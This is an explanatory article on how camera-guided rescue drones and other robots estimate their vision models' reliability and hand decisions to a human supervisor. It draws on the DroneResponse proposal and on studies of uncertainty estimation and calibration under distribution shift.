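# How vision-based robots lower their own autonomy when their perception becomes unreliable

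## What it means for a robot to lower its own autonomy

Many drones, cars and robot arms act on the output of a vision model, a trained program that turns camera images into detections, labels or control commands. Often the robot decides and acts by itself while a human supervisor watches and can step in. This arrangement depends heavily on the vision model, which tends to do worse in conditions that its training images did not cover. One engineering response is adaptive autonomy, in which the robot keeps estimating how reliable its vision model is. When the estimate falls, the robot stops making certain decisions alone and involves the supervisor.

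Suppose a rescue drone is searching a snowy river bank with a vision model that learned to find people from photographs taken on clear days. The camera picks up a dark shape, and the model labels it "person" with a score of 0.43. The drone could break off its search to follow the shape, or it could ask someone first. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) builds its proposal around a similar case, and in its design the choice depends on more than the score.

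### Why a high score is not enough

The 0.43 is a confidence score, the number a vision model attaches to one output. Abraham and colleagues define confidence as the probability that a decision is correct given the evidence the model considers. A raw score has that meaning only if the model is calibrated, so that about 43 in 100 of the outputs it scores at 0.43 are correct. Engineers check calibration by counting how many outputs at each score are correct, using images whose correct answers they already have.

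A model's confidence scores can match its overall accuracy in a test and still be far too high in rare conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test produces 1,000 detections with a score of 0.95. Of these, 990 come from clear weather, and 947 of them are right. The other ten come from snow, and three of them are right. In total, 950 of the 1,000 are right, which matches the score. If the drone then flies in snow, every detection belongs to the group that made up one per cent of the test. If the rate of three in ten holds, the model is wrong seven times in ten while still giving a score of 0.95. Ten detections are also far too few to measure that rate. Raising the score that the drone requires before it acts would not help much, because the wrong detections have the same high score as the right ones.

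Snow is a covariate here, meaning a measurable attribute of the scene that, like light or camera angle, may affect the vision model. In the strict sense, covariate shift means that the mix of inputs in operation differs from the mix in training, while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. A person lying in snow is still a person, but snowy images are far more common than they were in training, and the model had little practice on them. Abraham and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any difference between the training data and the data at prediction time. They warn that it can lead to wrong predictions with high confidence, and they call this a common problem in real-time detection.

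Engineers therefore estimate a second quantity, uncertainty, which is how far an output could vary. Some of it comes from the sensor, such as glare or a shaking camera mount. The rest comes from gaps in what the model has learned. One way to expose these gaps is to run slightly different versions of the model on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ. A steadier mount reduces sensor noise but doesn't fill the gaps, which requires more training images of unfamiliar conditions such as snow.

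Reliability is how far the vision model's outputs can be trusted in the present conditions, whereas a confidence score applies to a single detection. A score of 0.43 may indicate a small or half-hidden figure on a clear day, but it may mean very little in a snowstorm. Nobody can measure reliability directly during a flight, because the correct answers aren't available. The robot has to infer it from uncertainty or by comparing the scene with the training data, and either inference can be wrong.

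### Loops and levels

Engineers describe a supervisor's role by its relation to the machine's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) gives the usual distinction. A human-in-the-loop machine works for a time, then stops and waits for a person's command. A human-on-the-loop machine can carry out the whole task while a person monitors it and can override it. Nahavandi's example of the first is the Patriot antimissile system, which can select a target by rules that people have set but does not engage until an operator confirms. His example of the second is the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that searches, tracks and engages once someone has activated it, though the supervisor has an abort button.

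If the person does not respond, the machine stops in the first arrangement and carries on in the second. Abraham and colleagues follow Nahavandi's usage and describe their adaptation as a temporary switch from on-the-loop to in-the-loop behaviour. These terms are not quite standard, though. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and automated systems, uses "in the loop" to mean that the person directly controls the system, which is much more than approving its proposals.

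Autonomy levels make the idea of lowering autonomy precise enough to program. Each level defines which actions the robot may take without asking and what human involvement the rest require. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) uses four levels. With no autonomy, a person controls the robot by hand. With verified autonomy, the robot must ask for and receive approval before each action. With supervised autonomy, it acts by itself as long as a person is present and able to intervene. With unsupervised autonomy, it needs no human involvement. Moving from supervised to verified autonomy is the same as switching from on-the-loop to in-the-loop control.

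Their model sets the permitted levels for each combination of situation and action, so a robot can have different levels for different actions. The snow drone can keep steering and holding its altitude by itself while it needs permission to start following a possible victim. "Lowering autonomy" will usually mean a change this narrow.

### Where the levels came from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, manipulators and sensors in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They asked how the operator's control should vary with the degree of automation, and their work produced a ten-level scale for grading automation. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992.

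At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person. A drone that starts to follow a shape and then notifies its operator is at level 7 for that decision, while one that waits for the operator's approval before following is at level 5.

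A single scale gives the machine's whole job one level of autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into four kinds of function, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the snow, the drone's camera can keep collecting images and its vision model can keep labelling them, and only the level for selecting what to do next needs to drop. Later work has kept this split. *Designing by Degree*, a study of uncrewed naval vessels, presented three patterns of delegation to experts, who judged that a mixture of levels across the stages of a decision best fitted operations, regulation and technology.

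There is experimental evidence that the split matters to the human operator. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some had an aid that only laid out information, such as the distances between units. Others had an aid that ranked the options or named the best. Correct recommendations helped more than the information alone and saved time. Wrong ones sharply reduced the accuracy of people's choices, while people with the information aid suffered no such loss. Wrong recommendations also did more harm when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people had fewer occasions to learn to doubt it.

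This was a simulated battle, so the numbers do not apply to rescues. Still, it suggests that when a detection is uncertain, the drone should send its supervisor the pictures, not just a box marked "person" and a button to confirm it.

### Who makes the change

A further step beyond these scales was to let the level of autonomy change while the machine is running. Inagaki traces this idea to a US Air Force-funded project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, and they began to question why a task had to belong permanently to either one. Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, in which the person and the computer work on a function at the same time, from trading control, in which responsibility passes back and forth. A handover,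 in which the robot passes a decision or direct control to its supervisor, is a form of trading.

Roboticists now speak of adjustable autonomy, which Basich and colleagues define as a system's ability to change its level of autonomy while it carries out a plan. The definition doesn't specify who starts the change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call a system adaptable when the person decides what to automate and when, and adaptive when the system does. An adaptable system gives the person one more job, possibly at the worst moment. An adaptive system spares the person that work but is harder to predict, and an unexpected change can leave the supervisor less sure of what is going on. When vision is failing, I think the case for an adaptive system is fairly strong for any supervisor watching several drones, because the supervisor may have no sign that the model has gone wrong until the robot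 gives one.

Most early research on changing a system's level of automation dealt with the operator's difficulties rather than the machine's. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five kinds of trigger for a change: critical events in the mission, the operator's measured performance, the operator's physiology, a model of the operator, and combinations of these. Nearly all of them are based on the person, and the usual response is more automation. They describe a study by Hilburn and colleagues in which air traffic controllers had a lower workload when a computer aid turned on only above a traffic threshold than when it was always on. A robot that lowers its autonomy when its vision is unreliable monitors itself instead, and its response gives the person more to do. Its estimate of the vision model's reliability contains no information about whether the supervisor is free to take on that work.

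### The six steps

A robot that lowers its own autonomy because of its vision goes through a chain of six steps, though some designs leave one out.

1. The robot estimates the reliability of its vision model. The component that watches the model during operation and flags probable failure is a runtime monitor.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold that engineers have set beforehand.
3. If the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, the robot changes its autonomy level, perhaps for a single action.
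4. It alerts the supervisor. Timing matters here as well as accuracy. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire during an aircraft's take-off, when the system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has reached, say, 400 feet.
5. The supervisor confirms, rejects or takes over the decision. If no answer comes in time, the robot needs a fallback, an action such as stopping or landing that brings it to a safer state without the supervisor.
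6. The robot restores its autonomy once conditions allow.

The last step, restoring autonomy, is easy to neglect. If the robot lowers and restores its autonomy at the same threshold, a reading that hovers around that threshold will switch it back and forth, with an alert each time. Abraham and colleagues add a hysteresis band, a margin that keeps small fluctuations from counting as changes. For example, a drone might lower its autonomy when uncertainty rises above 0.30 and restore it only when uncertainty falls below 0.20. Some designs also require a person's consent to raise autonomy. The system that Basich and colleagues describe must get permission before it tries a level that its current rules do not allow.

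Detection, alert, human response and manoeuvre must all be completed before harm occurs. A drone circling a snowfield can probably wait a minute for an answer, while a car closing on a pedestrian has seconds. The supervisor may also be slow to understand the situation. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs that gave operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

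### False alarms and missed failures

A runtime monitor can raise a false alarm, by flagging a vision model that is working, or miss a failure, by not flagging one that is failing. The table shows both errors alongside the two correct outcomes, using invented counts for 1,000 detections, 20 of which the vision model gets wrong. In this example, the monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct detections.

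| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision model is failing** | Correct warning: 18 | Missed failure: 2 |
| **Vision model is working** | False alarm: 49 | Correct silence: 931 |

Of the 67 alerts the supervisor receives, 49 are false, or nearly three in four. Failures are rare, so even a small error rate on the many good detections produces more false alerts than real ones. Suppose engineers make the monitor less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the good detections but catches only 14 of the 20 failures. The supervisor then gets about 24 alerts instead of 67, but the monitor misses six failures instead of two.

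Adjusting the threshold trades false alarms against missed failures, and only a monitor that is better at telling good detections from bad can reduce both. Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences of each error. If the rescue drone raises a false alarm, the supervisor has to look at some video, which takes little effort unless several drones send alerts at once. If the monitor misses a failure, the drone may follow a floating log down the river, and nobody has any particular reason to check.

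## DroneResponse: a rescue drone that asks before it acts

In 2021, Abraham and colleagues wrote a proposal for DroneResponse, a University of Notre Dame system that flies several small drones together on emergency missions, such as searching for a person in a river. A supervisor can't follow every video stream closely, so each drone makes routine decisions alone. The proposal deals mainly with one of these decisions, whether a drone that may have found a victim should stop searching and follow that person.

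*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's architecture. Software on each drone runs above the autopilot and keeps the drone in one of several modes, such as searching or tracking. The vision model also runs on board. A ground control station coordinates the drones and sends their positions, alerts and video to the supervisor's screen. In an emergency, a person can command a drone directly with a hand-held radio controller. To follow a possible victim, a drone must change from search mode to tracking mode, and the 2021 proposal sets out when it may do so without permission.

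### The reliability rule

Each drone holds a true-or-false value named loss_of_reliability. The value becomes true in either of two cases:

- the uncertainty of the vision model exceeds uncertainty_threshold
- a score for how well the training images cover the present scene falls below covariate_coverage

The rule flags a detection if either measurement is bad, because the two can disagree. A sharp picture of a snowy bank may produce steady outputs, and so low uncertainty, even if the training images contained almost no snow. A blurred picture on a clear day may produce high uncertainty even though the training images covered similar conditions. Flagging on either measurement also causes more false alarms. If each measurement independently flagged 5 per cent of good detections by mistake, the combined rule would wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent.

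Three requirements then combine this value with the confidence score of the detection.

1. **Track and notify.** If the score reaches the detection threshold and loss_of_reliability is false, the drone switches to tracking and informs the supervisor.
2. **Ask permission.** If the score reaches the detection threshold but loss_of_reliability is true, the drone temporarily lowers its autonomy level. It raises a high-priority alert that requests permission to track.
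3. **Alert and carry on.** If the score lies between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone raises a low-priority alert and continues its current task.

### The snow example, one change at a time

In the paper's example, the confidence score of 0.43 is above the detection threshold of 0.4, but there is snow, which is too rare in the training images. The snow makes loss_of_reliability true, so the drone asks permission. The supervisor can confirm the sighting, or reject it and send the drone back to its search. The supervisor can also request more pictures, and the drone then streams video from a new position.

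The table starts from this case and changes one input in each row. The paper gives no values for the other quantities, so the table uses invented ones: an alert threshold of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.25 against a limit of 0.30, and a coverage score of 0.02 against a minimum of 0.10.

| Change from the paper's example | loss_of_reliability | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| No change | True | Asks permission to track |
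| More snow in the training images raises coverage to 0.15 | False | Tracks and notifies |
| Glare raises uncertainty to 0.35 | True | Asks permission to track |
| Confidence score rises to 0.95 | True | Asks permission to track |
| Confidence score falls to 0.39 | True | Sends a low-priority alert and keeps searching |
| Confidence score falls to 0.15 | True | Keeps searching, with no alert |
| Engineers raise the detection threshold to 0.5 | True | Sends a low-priority alert and keeps searching |

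If the vision model mistakes a log for a person in snow with a confidence score of 0.95, the drone still needs the supervisor's agreement before going after it, as long as the coverage score correctly reflects the snow. This is the main advantage over a fixed threshold.

The rows with lower scores show that the three requirements guard against false sightings much better than against missed victims. The drone asks for help only when the vision model gives a fairly high score, but loss_of_reliability means that the model's scores deserve little trust. A person half-covered by snow might score 0.15, and the drone would fly past without alerting anyone.

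Engineers could lower the alert threshold whenever loss_of_reliability is true, though this would produce more alerts. The change would fit the proposal by Abraham and colleagues, who list changing the confidence threshold among the ways to adjust a drone's autonomy. In the river example, the drone moves only after the supervisor requests more imagery, but a drone could also try to get a better view before it involves anyone. Abraham and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai and Mostofi in which a robot that is unsure about some of its images chooses between moving to a better viewpoint and asking a remote operator.

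### Three states and a margin between them

The uncertainty estimator produces a continuous stream of values between 0 and 1, which the software sorts into three states. "Confident" means the supervisor need not intervene, "uncertain" means intervention may be necessary, and "no confidence" means it is required. These states describe the vision model's reliability, not the confidence score of a single detection.

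The requirements use only a true-or-false value, and the paper does not specify which value the middle state, "uncertain", should produce. That choice greatly affects the supervisor's workload. Abraham and colleagues would tune the boundaries with field data and an "intervention budget", which reflects safety, how often events occur and how many people are available. A team with one supervisor for six drones might have to treat "uncertain" as good enough for tracking, while a team with three supervisors could have the drones ask each time.

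The hysteresis band applies to changes between these states. Suppose successive uncertainty readings are 0.28, 0.31, 0.29, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.19. With 0.30 as the only threshold, the drone lowers its autonomy at 0.31, restores it at 0.29, lowers it again at 0.32 and restores it at 0.27. If it must wait for a reading below 0.20 before restoring its autonomy, it lowers it once, at 0.31, and restores it at 0.19.

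The band also has a drawback. If the weather clears and uncertainty settles at 0.22, the drone keeps asking for permission indefinitely, even though a reading of 0.22 would never have made it start asking. A wide band suits a gusty day when the camera shakes, but it can keep taking up the supervisor's time long after conditions improve.

### When several drones ask at once

Snow falls on every drone in the area, so their vision models are likely to become unreliable at the same time. Abraham and colleagues anticipate that a supervisor may receive more alerts than one person can handle. In that case, the system ranks the events and the supervisor deals with the most important, while the other drones "make their best judgments" until the supervisor can review those judgments and confirm or refute them.

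This exception undoes much of the rule, because a drone low on the list acts on the output of a vision model it has just classed as unreliable, only because the supervisor is busy. In a river search the harm may be small, since a drone that has followed a log can go back. But its stretch of river goes unsearched in the meantime, and several drones could make the same mistake at once. A more cautious default would be to keep to the search pattern and store the images for later review, though this would lose time if the sighting were real.

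### Untested thresholds and five open challenges

The 2021 paper is a proposal. The group had built some of the parts, including a classifier that labels the weather in a video stream, and had tried a program that marks the river and people in rescue footage from the South Bend Fire Department. It had not tested the thresholds or combined all the parts in DroneResponse, so the paper gives no evidence of how often a drone would ask for help or how often those requests would be justified.

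The paper also limits the method to tasks in which people have time to react and give guidance. For faster decisions, it suggests only that the drone could warn the supervisor that it is acting on unreliable vision.

Three of their five open challenges concern covariates. Engineers have to discover which attributes of a scene affect the vision model, alone or in combination, and some of these may have no obvious human description. They also have to label the training images with those attributes. Standard image collections label objects such as "person" but not the weather or the light, and labelling by hand is slow. Finally, the drone has to recognise the same attributes during a flight, using its sensors, weather services or the supervisor's observations.

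Another challenge is safety assurance, which means assembling evidence that the whole system is safe enough to use. For DroneResponse, this evidence would have to show that the thresholds balance the drone's freedom to act and the supervisor's involvement well. Testing the vision model alone is not enough to show this, because the result also depends on how the supervisor responds to alerts.

The remaining challenge is human-machine interaction. Asking a person adds a second opinion but also a new source of error. Supervisors may trust a drone too much, lose track of the mission and then decide without understanding the situation.

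### Can the supervisor tell when the drone is wrong?

The group examined this problem the same year in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021). They showed people recorded missions of about 90 seconds each, flown by simulated drones, on the DroneResponse screen. The drones announced what they had detected and how they were responding, and some announcements were false. The analysis covered 78 crowd workers without drone experience, who each watched one of five missions, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

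In one mission a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the sighting. Crowd workers understood only 23 per cent of the mission's status, compared with 62.5 per cent in a mission where a drone correctly detected mist. In the mission with the false sighting, 81 per cent of the crowd workers examined the video or mentioned wanting to, and the most common complaint was difficulty recognising objects in it.

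This finding is relevant to the snow example, but the drone in the study tracked and notified without asking permission first. A person who must press "confirm" may look more carefully, which the experiment did not test. Even then, an alert helps only if the supervisor can see something the vision model missed, and snow or distance can keep both from seeing clearly.

Two other missions each contained a real person and a false report of mist, announced by different drones. With short explanations, 64 per cent of crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. This is weak evidence that short explanations are easier to understand. If the 78 workers were spread evenly, about 16 watched each mission, so the gap amounts to two or three people. The two missions were also separate recordings.

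Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every mission included some form of explanation. It does show that a written reason was not enough to make most people notice an error.

Simultaneous events made checking harder. Only about 20 per cent of crowd workers reported viewing the video from both drones in the missions with the real person and the false mist. Median workload scores were 86 and 84.5 in those missions, compared with 66 in the mission with a single false sighting. The authors recommend showing no more than four critical pieces of information and prompting the supervisor to inspect the video when a drone is unsure. Participants watched recordings and could not control anything, so the study measured their understanding of a mission rather than their ability to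 intervene.

### When no answer comes

The 2021 requirement to ask permission has no time limit. Cleland-Huang and colleagues added one in their 2022 framework, which adds human involvement to a standard control loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. When a drone detects an object with low reliability, it alerts the supervisor, who watches the video and selects "confirm" or "reject". If nobody answers within a waiting period, the system records that nobody responded and returns responsibility to the drone.

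The procedure does not specify how long the drone should wait for an answer or what it should do if none comes. Engineers still have to choose that default. After the same snowy image, the drone could resume its search, treating silence as a refusal, or start tracking, treating silence as consent. In the second case, the drone no longer needs the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor has only a limited time to object.

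The framework also ranks alerts. The screen always shows essential alerts, while others have a priority from 1 to 5 and appear only if they do not push the total above a set maximum. People and software can change the priorities during a mission, and the system may adjust how often it sends alerts if the supervisor starts answering more slowly. This protects the supervisor's attention, but the waiting period for a badly ranked request can run out before the supervisor sees it.

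Even a prompt answer may not solve the problem. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying close to a river on a sunny day. Reflections from the water disturb its sensors, its altitude fluctuates, and a failsafe starts to land it in the river. The supervisor orders it to climb, but it descends again once its own control resumes. The researchers suggest detecting this cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until the supervisor restores it, so that regaining autonomy does not depend on the faulty sensor.

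### From the beach to the simulator

*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes a live search-and-rescue demonstration of DroneResponse in August 2022 with a local fire department's water-rescue team. Four six-rotor drones searched assigned areas using onboard vision and streamed video when they made a potential sighting. The demonstration followed rigorous testing and took place beside a crowded beach.

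That is evidence that the equipment could support a real search, but it does not validate the reliability rule. Validating the rule would require counting its false alarms and missed failures, in bad conditions as well as summer weather. No field trial that measured the 2021 rule this way seems to have appeared by mid-2026.

The same 2023 paper also describes flights at an active airbase that collected long-distance images of people from different heights and camera angles. *NOMAD* (2023) presented a dataset of aerial images of partly hidden people, and *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) applied methods from the study of human vision to detecting them. Better images of hidden people may reduce how often a drone needs to ask, but they don't determine when it should ask.

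From 2025 the group studied a larger decision, how a drone should respond to an unexpected clue, such as a hat in a lake. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, describe CAIRN, a system that uses a large language model to assess what a clue means for the search. A separate probability model ranks five search strategies, and this ranking helps determine whether a drone may change its plan on its own.

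In one example, searching the region around the last sighting has a probability of 65 per cent. A drone may continue that search or switch to it without asking, but it needs approval to switch to another strategy. In another example, four strategies have probabilities between 21 and 23 per cent, and the drone may switch among them if it notifies the supervisor.

The drone gets more freedom here when uncertainty is greater, which looks like a reversal of the 2021 rule, but this uncertainty is about which strategy to choose rather than what the drone sees. When several strategies are about equally promising, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on average, and a supervisor may have no better basis for choosing. When the vision model is unreliable, a person looking at the image may know something that the drone does not. A rule that supervision should always increase with uncertainty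 would therefore be too simple for a system that makes both kinds of decision.

The CAIRN team tested it in simulation, with seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. In a search for a girl near a lake, a red hat on the shoreline raised the probability of a water search, but not enough to trigger an automatic change. The supervisor approved the switch, and a drone found the girl. Each stage that used the language model took 30 to 45 seconds, so this kind of reasoning suits search planning much better than urgent manoeuvres. The team had flight-tested the onboard computer and planned to deploy the full system physically by autumn 2025.

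In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025) then added an outside check on the language model's plans. A separate model uses the terrain, the time elapsed and the typical behaviour of lost people to estimate where the missing person could be. It compares the proposed search area with the alternatives, then accepts the plan, rejects it or alerts a person.

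The team tested this check on ten missions, half of them drawn from news reports of real searches, and varied the clues and elapsed times. When the clue lay in the area where the missing person was likely to be, the check accepted 53 per cent of plans, sent 43 per cent to a supervisor and rejected 5 per cent. For distant clues, it accepted 26 per cent, sent 30 per cent to a supervisor and rejected 44 per cent. These figures indicate how often the drones would ask, which the 2021 paper could not estimate. The tests did not measure how often asking was right, because they involved no supervisors and did not follow each plan through to a rescue.

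Acceptance rose when the outside model used the clue to update its estimate before evaluating the plan. That is sensible if the hat belongs to the missing girl, but if the system has misjudged the hat, the same error affects both the plan and the check on it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge this danger of shared evidence. They also list the timing of handovers as an open challenge, since a system can interrupt people too often or involve them too late. They had not yet verified the method in the field.

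In the most recent work, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) treat a supervisor's spoken, gestured or on-screen command as a request that the drone must check before it moves. The drone estimates whether it has understood the command, then checks the terrain, nearby drones and its own flight limits. In the baseline design, each request can move the drone at most one metre sideways, forward or backward. If a supervisor orders the drone to move right and there is a steep slope on that side, the drone shortens or refuses the movement. The evidence so far is an initial laboratory test with voice and on-screen commands.

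## Steering and image-recognition tests: does a model's uncertainty warn of failure?

The DroneResponse rule needs an uncertainty value that the drone can calculate in flight. Abraham and colleagues adopted a method that Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019) developed for robots in general in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. It gives the uncertainty as a variance, a measure of spread. The variance is useful as a warning only if it tends to be high when the model is wrong and low when it is right. The experimental evidence for this pattern is fairly good in familiar conditions but weaker in unfamiliar ones such as snow, where the drone most needs the warning.

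### How the method calculates uncertainty

Assumed density filtering estimates how much sensor noise could change a neural network's answer. It takes the typical size of the noise in each pixel from the camera's data sheet or a calibration test, and assumes that this noise follows a bell curve. Each unit in the network passes on a mean and a variance, instead of the usual single number, and each layer calculates new means and variances from the ones it receives. The variance from the last layer shows how much the answer could change because of the noise. This is an approximation because the method treats the units as independent and their values as bell curves at every layer.

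Detecting gaps in what the network has learned requires a different technique, dropout sampling. The robot runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of units each time. Loquercio and colleagues explain that this works because a network that has seen many similar images develops redundant ways of representing them, so losing a few units hardly changes its output. It has no such redundancy for a rare image, so its output varies from one pass to the next.

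The total variance combines both parts:

total variance = (1/T) × Σ [vₜ + (μₜ − μ̄)²]

T is the number of passes, μₜ is the output of pass t, vₜ is the noise variance that reached the output in pass t, and μ̄ is the mean of the outputs. The total is the average noise variance that reached the output plus the variance of the outputs.

Suppose the drone's vision model makes four passes over the dark shape in the snow and gives scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.43. The differences from the mean are −0.08, 0.02, −0.03 and 0.09, and the average of their squares is 0.00395. If the mean propagated variance is 0.004, the total variance is 0.00795. Its square root is about 0.09, so the score is roughly 0.43 ± 0.09. One of the four passes fell below the detection threshold of 0.4.

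Engineers must convert a variance of 0.008 to DroneResponse's scale of 0 to 1 before the system can compare it with its threshold. Abraham and colleagues don't specify the conversion, so a limit such as 0.30 has no definite meaning until engineers choose one.

The method needs no retraining, which makes it practical for anyone who already has a working vision model. Engineers try 20 dropout rates on labelled data and keep the one whose variances best match the model's actual errors. The two parts of the total uncertainty also interact, because sensor noise carries through every pass. A very noisy image can therefore increase the spread between passes even if the scene is common.

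### Steering a car and flying a simulated quadrotor

Loquercio and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They used about 70,000 images recorded from a car in six settings, and kept one of the six for testing. Each estimate used 20 passes. They scored the uncertainty with negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. This measure penalises a small variance on a wrong answer heavily and a needlessly large variance on a right answer more mildly.

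The method of Loquercio and colleagues scored −1.0 (lower is better), compared with −0.72 for dropout sampling alone and −0.89 for noise propagation alone. Kendall and Gal's method, which trains the network to output its own variance, scored slightly better at −1.1, but its typical steering error was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method of Loquercio and colleagues. The gain was larger in a test of predicting how objects in a video would move next, where the new method scored 4.07 and the best rival 5.28.

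The control experiment comes closest to a robot that lowers its own autonomy. A simulated quadrotor used a standard physics model that leaves out air drag, and a small network predicted corrections for the drag. Whenever the network's uncertainty rose above five times its usual average, the quadrotor dropped the correction and used the physics model alone. On a figure-of-eight path at up to 7 metres per second, the tracking error was 0.299 with the physics model alone, 0.255 with the network always on, and 0.234 when the quadrotor dropped uncertain corrections. That last error was 8 per cent lower than with the network always on. On a circular path the improvement was only 2 per cent.

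This network used measurements of the quadrotor's motion, not camera images, so we can infer little about vision from the result. It does show that an uncertainty threshold can improve control when the robot has a reasonable alternative to fall back on, but a rescue drone that stops relying on its vision model has no equivalent formula for finding people.

Loquercio and colleagues also tested their method with a wrong noise estimate. They set the expected noise variance to 0.01, then increased the real noise in the steering images. The log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from 0.95 to 0.30 at a real variance of 0.05, and to 0.11 at 0.1. The researchers describe this as a graceful decline. Their method beat all three rivals at 0.1, but two of them did better at 0.05. On a drone, glare and vibration can change the noise from minute to minute, so a figure from the data sheet may often be wrong.

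None of these experiments counted false alarms and missed failures. An average score can look good even if the variance stays low on the few images that would cause a crash.

### What happens as the images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several kinds of uncertainty estimate on images that became steadily less like the training data. They distorted photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The objects in the pictures stayed the same, so this was covariate shift in the strict sense.

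The researchers measured calibration by the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions with similar confidence scores, found the gap in each group between the average score and the share of predictions that were correct, and averaged those gaps. If the scores in a group average 0.90 and 70 per cent of its predictions are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

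The table shows this error for four of the methods. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on ordinary validation images, which makes all its scores more or less extreme without changing its answers. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The upper quartile is the error that the worst quarter of the 80 distorted versions reached or exceeded.

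| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 points | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such benefit, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their larger size.

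Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images but fell behind other methods when the images shifted, because its constant had been fitted only to the validation images. In a separate test on advertising data, it made the predicted probabilities worse than no correction at all once the data had shifted. Good calibration before a mission is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in a snowstorm.

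On ImageNet, dropout sampling was better calibrated than the single network, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it also penalises predictions that are well calibrated but uninformative. For example, a model that gives every image the same confidence score can be perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to decide which images a supervisor should see.

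Newer networks still have this problem. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports ensemble results on the same kind of distorted ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell from 73 per cent under the mildest distortion to 36 per cent under the strongest, and the Brier score doubled from 0.38 to 0.76.

Artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to real ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. The best calibrated were ensembles of models that started from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. Recent methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Better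 calibration under shift also often meant worse calibration in familiar conditions, so a search team would get extra alerts on clear days.

### What each method costs on a robot

Dropout sampling with 20 passes takes about 20 times the computation of a single pass but requires storing only one network. An ensemble multiplies both computation and storage by the number of networks. Loquercio and colleagues produced about ten estimates a second with 20 passes on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. At that rate, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres between estimates. A small drone's onboard computer would probably be slower.

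Dropout varies one trained network, so its passes share most of what that network has learned. An ensemble requires more computation, but its separately trained networks can arrive at different solutions, and an unfamiliar image is more likely to make them disagree. This probably explains much of the ensemble's advantage under strong distortion.

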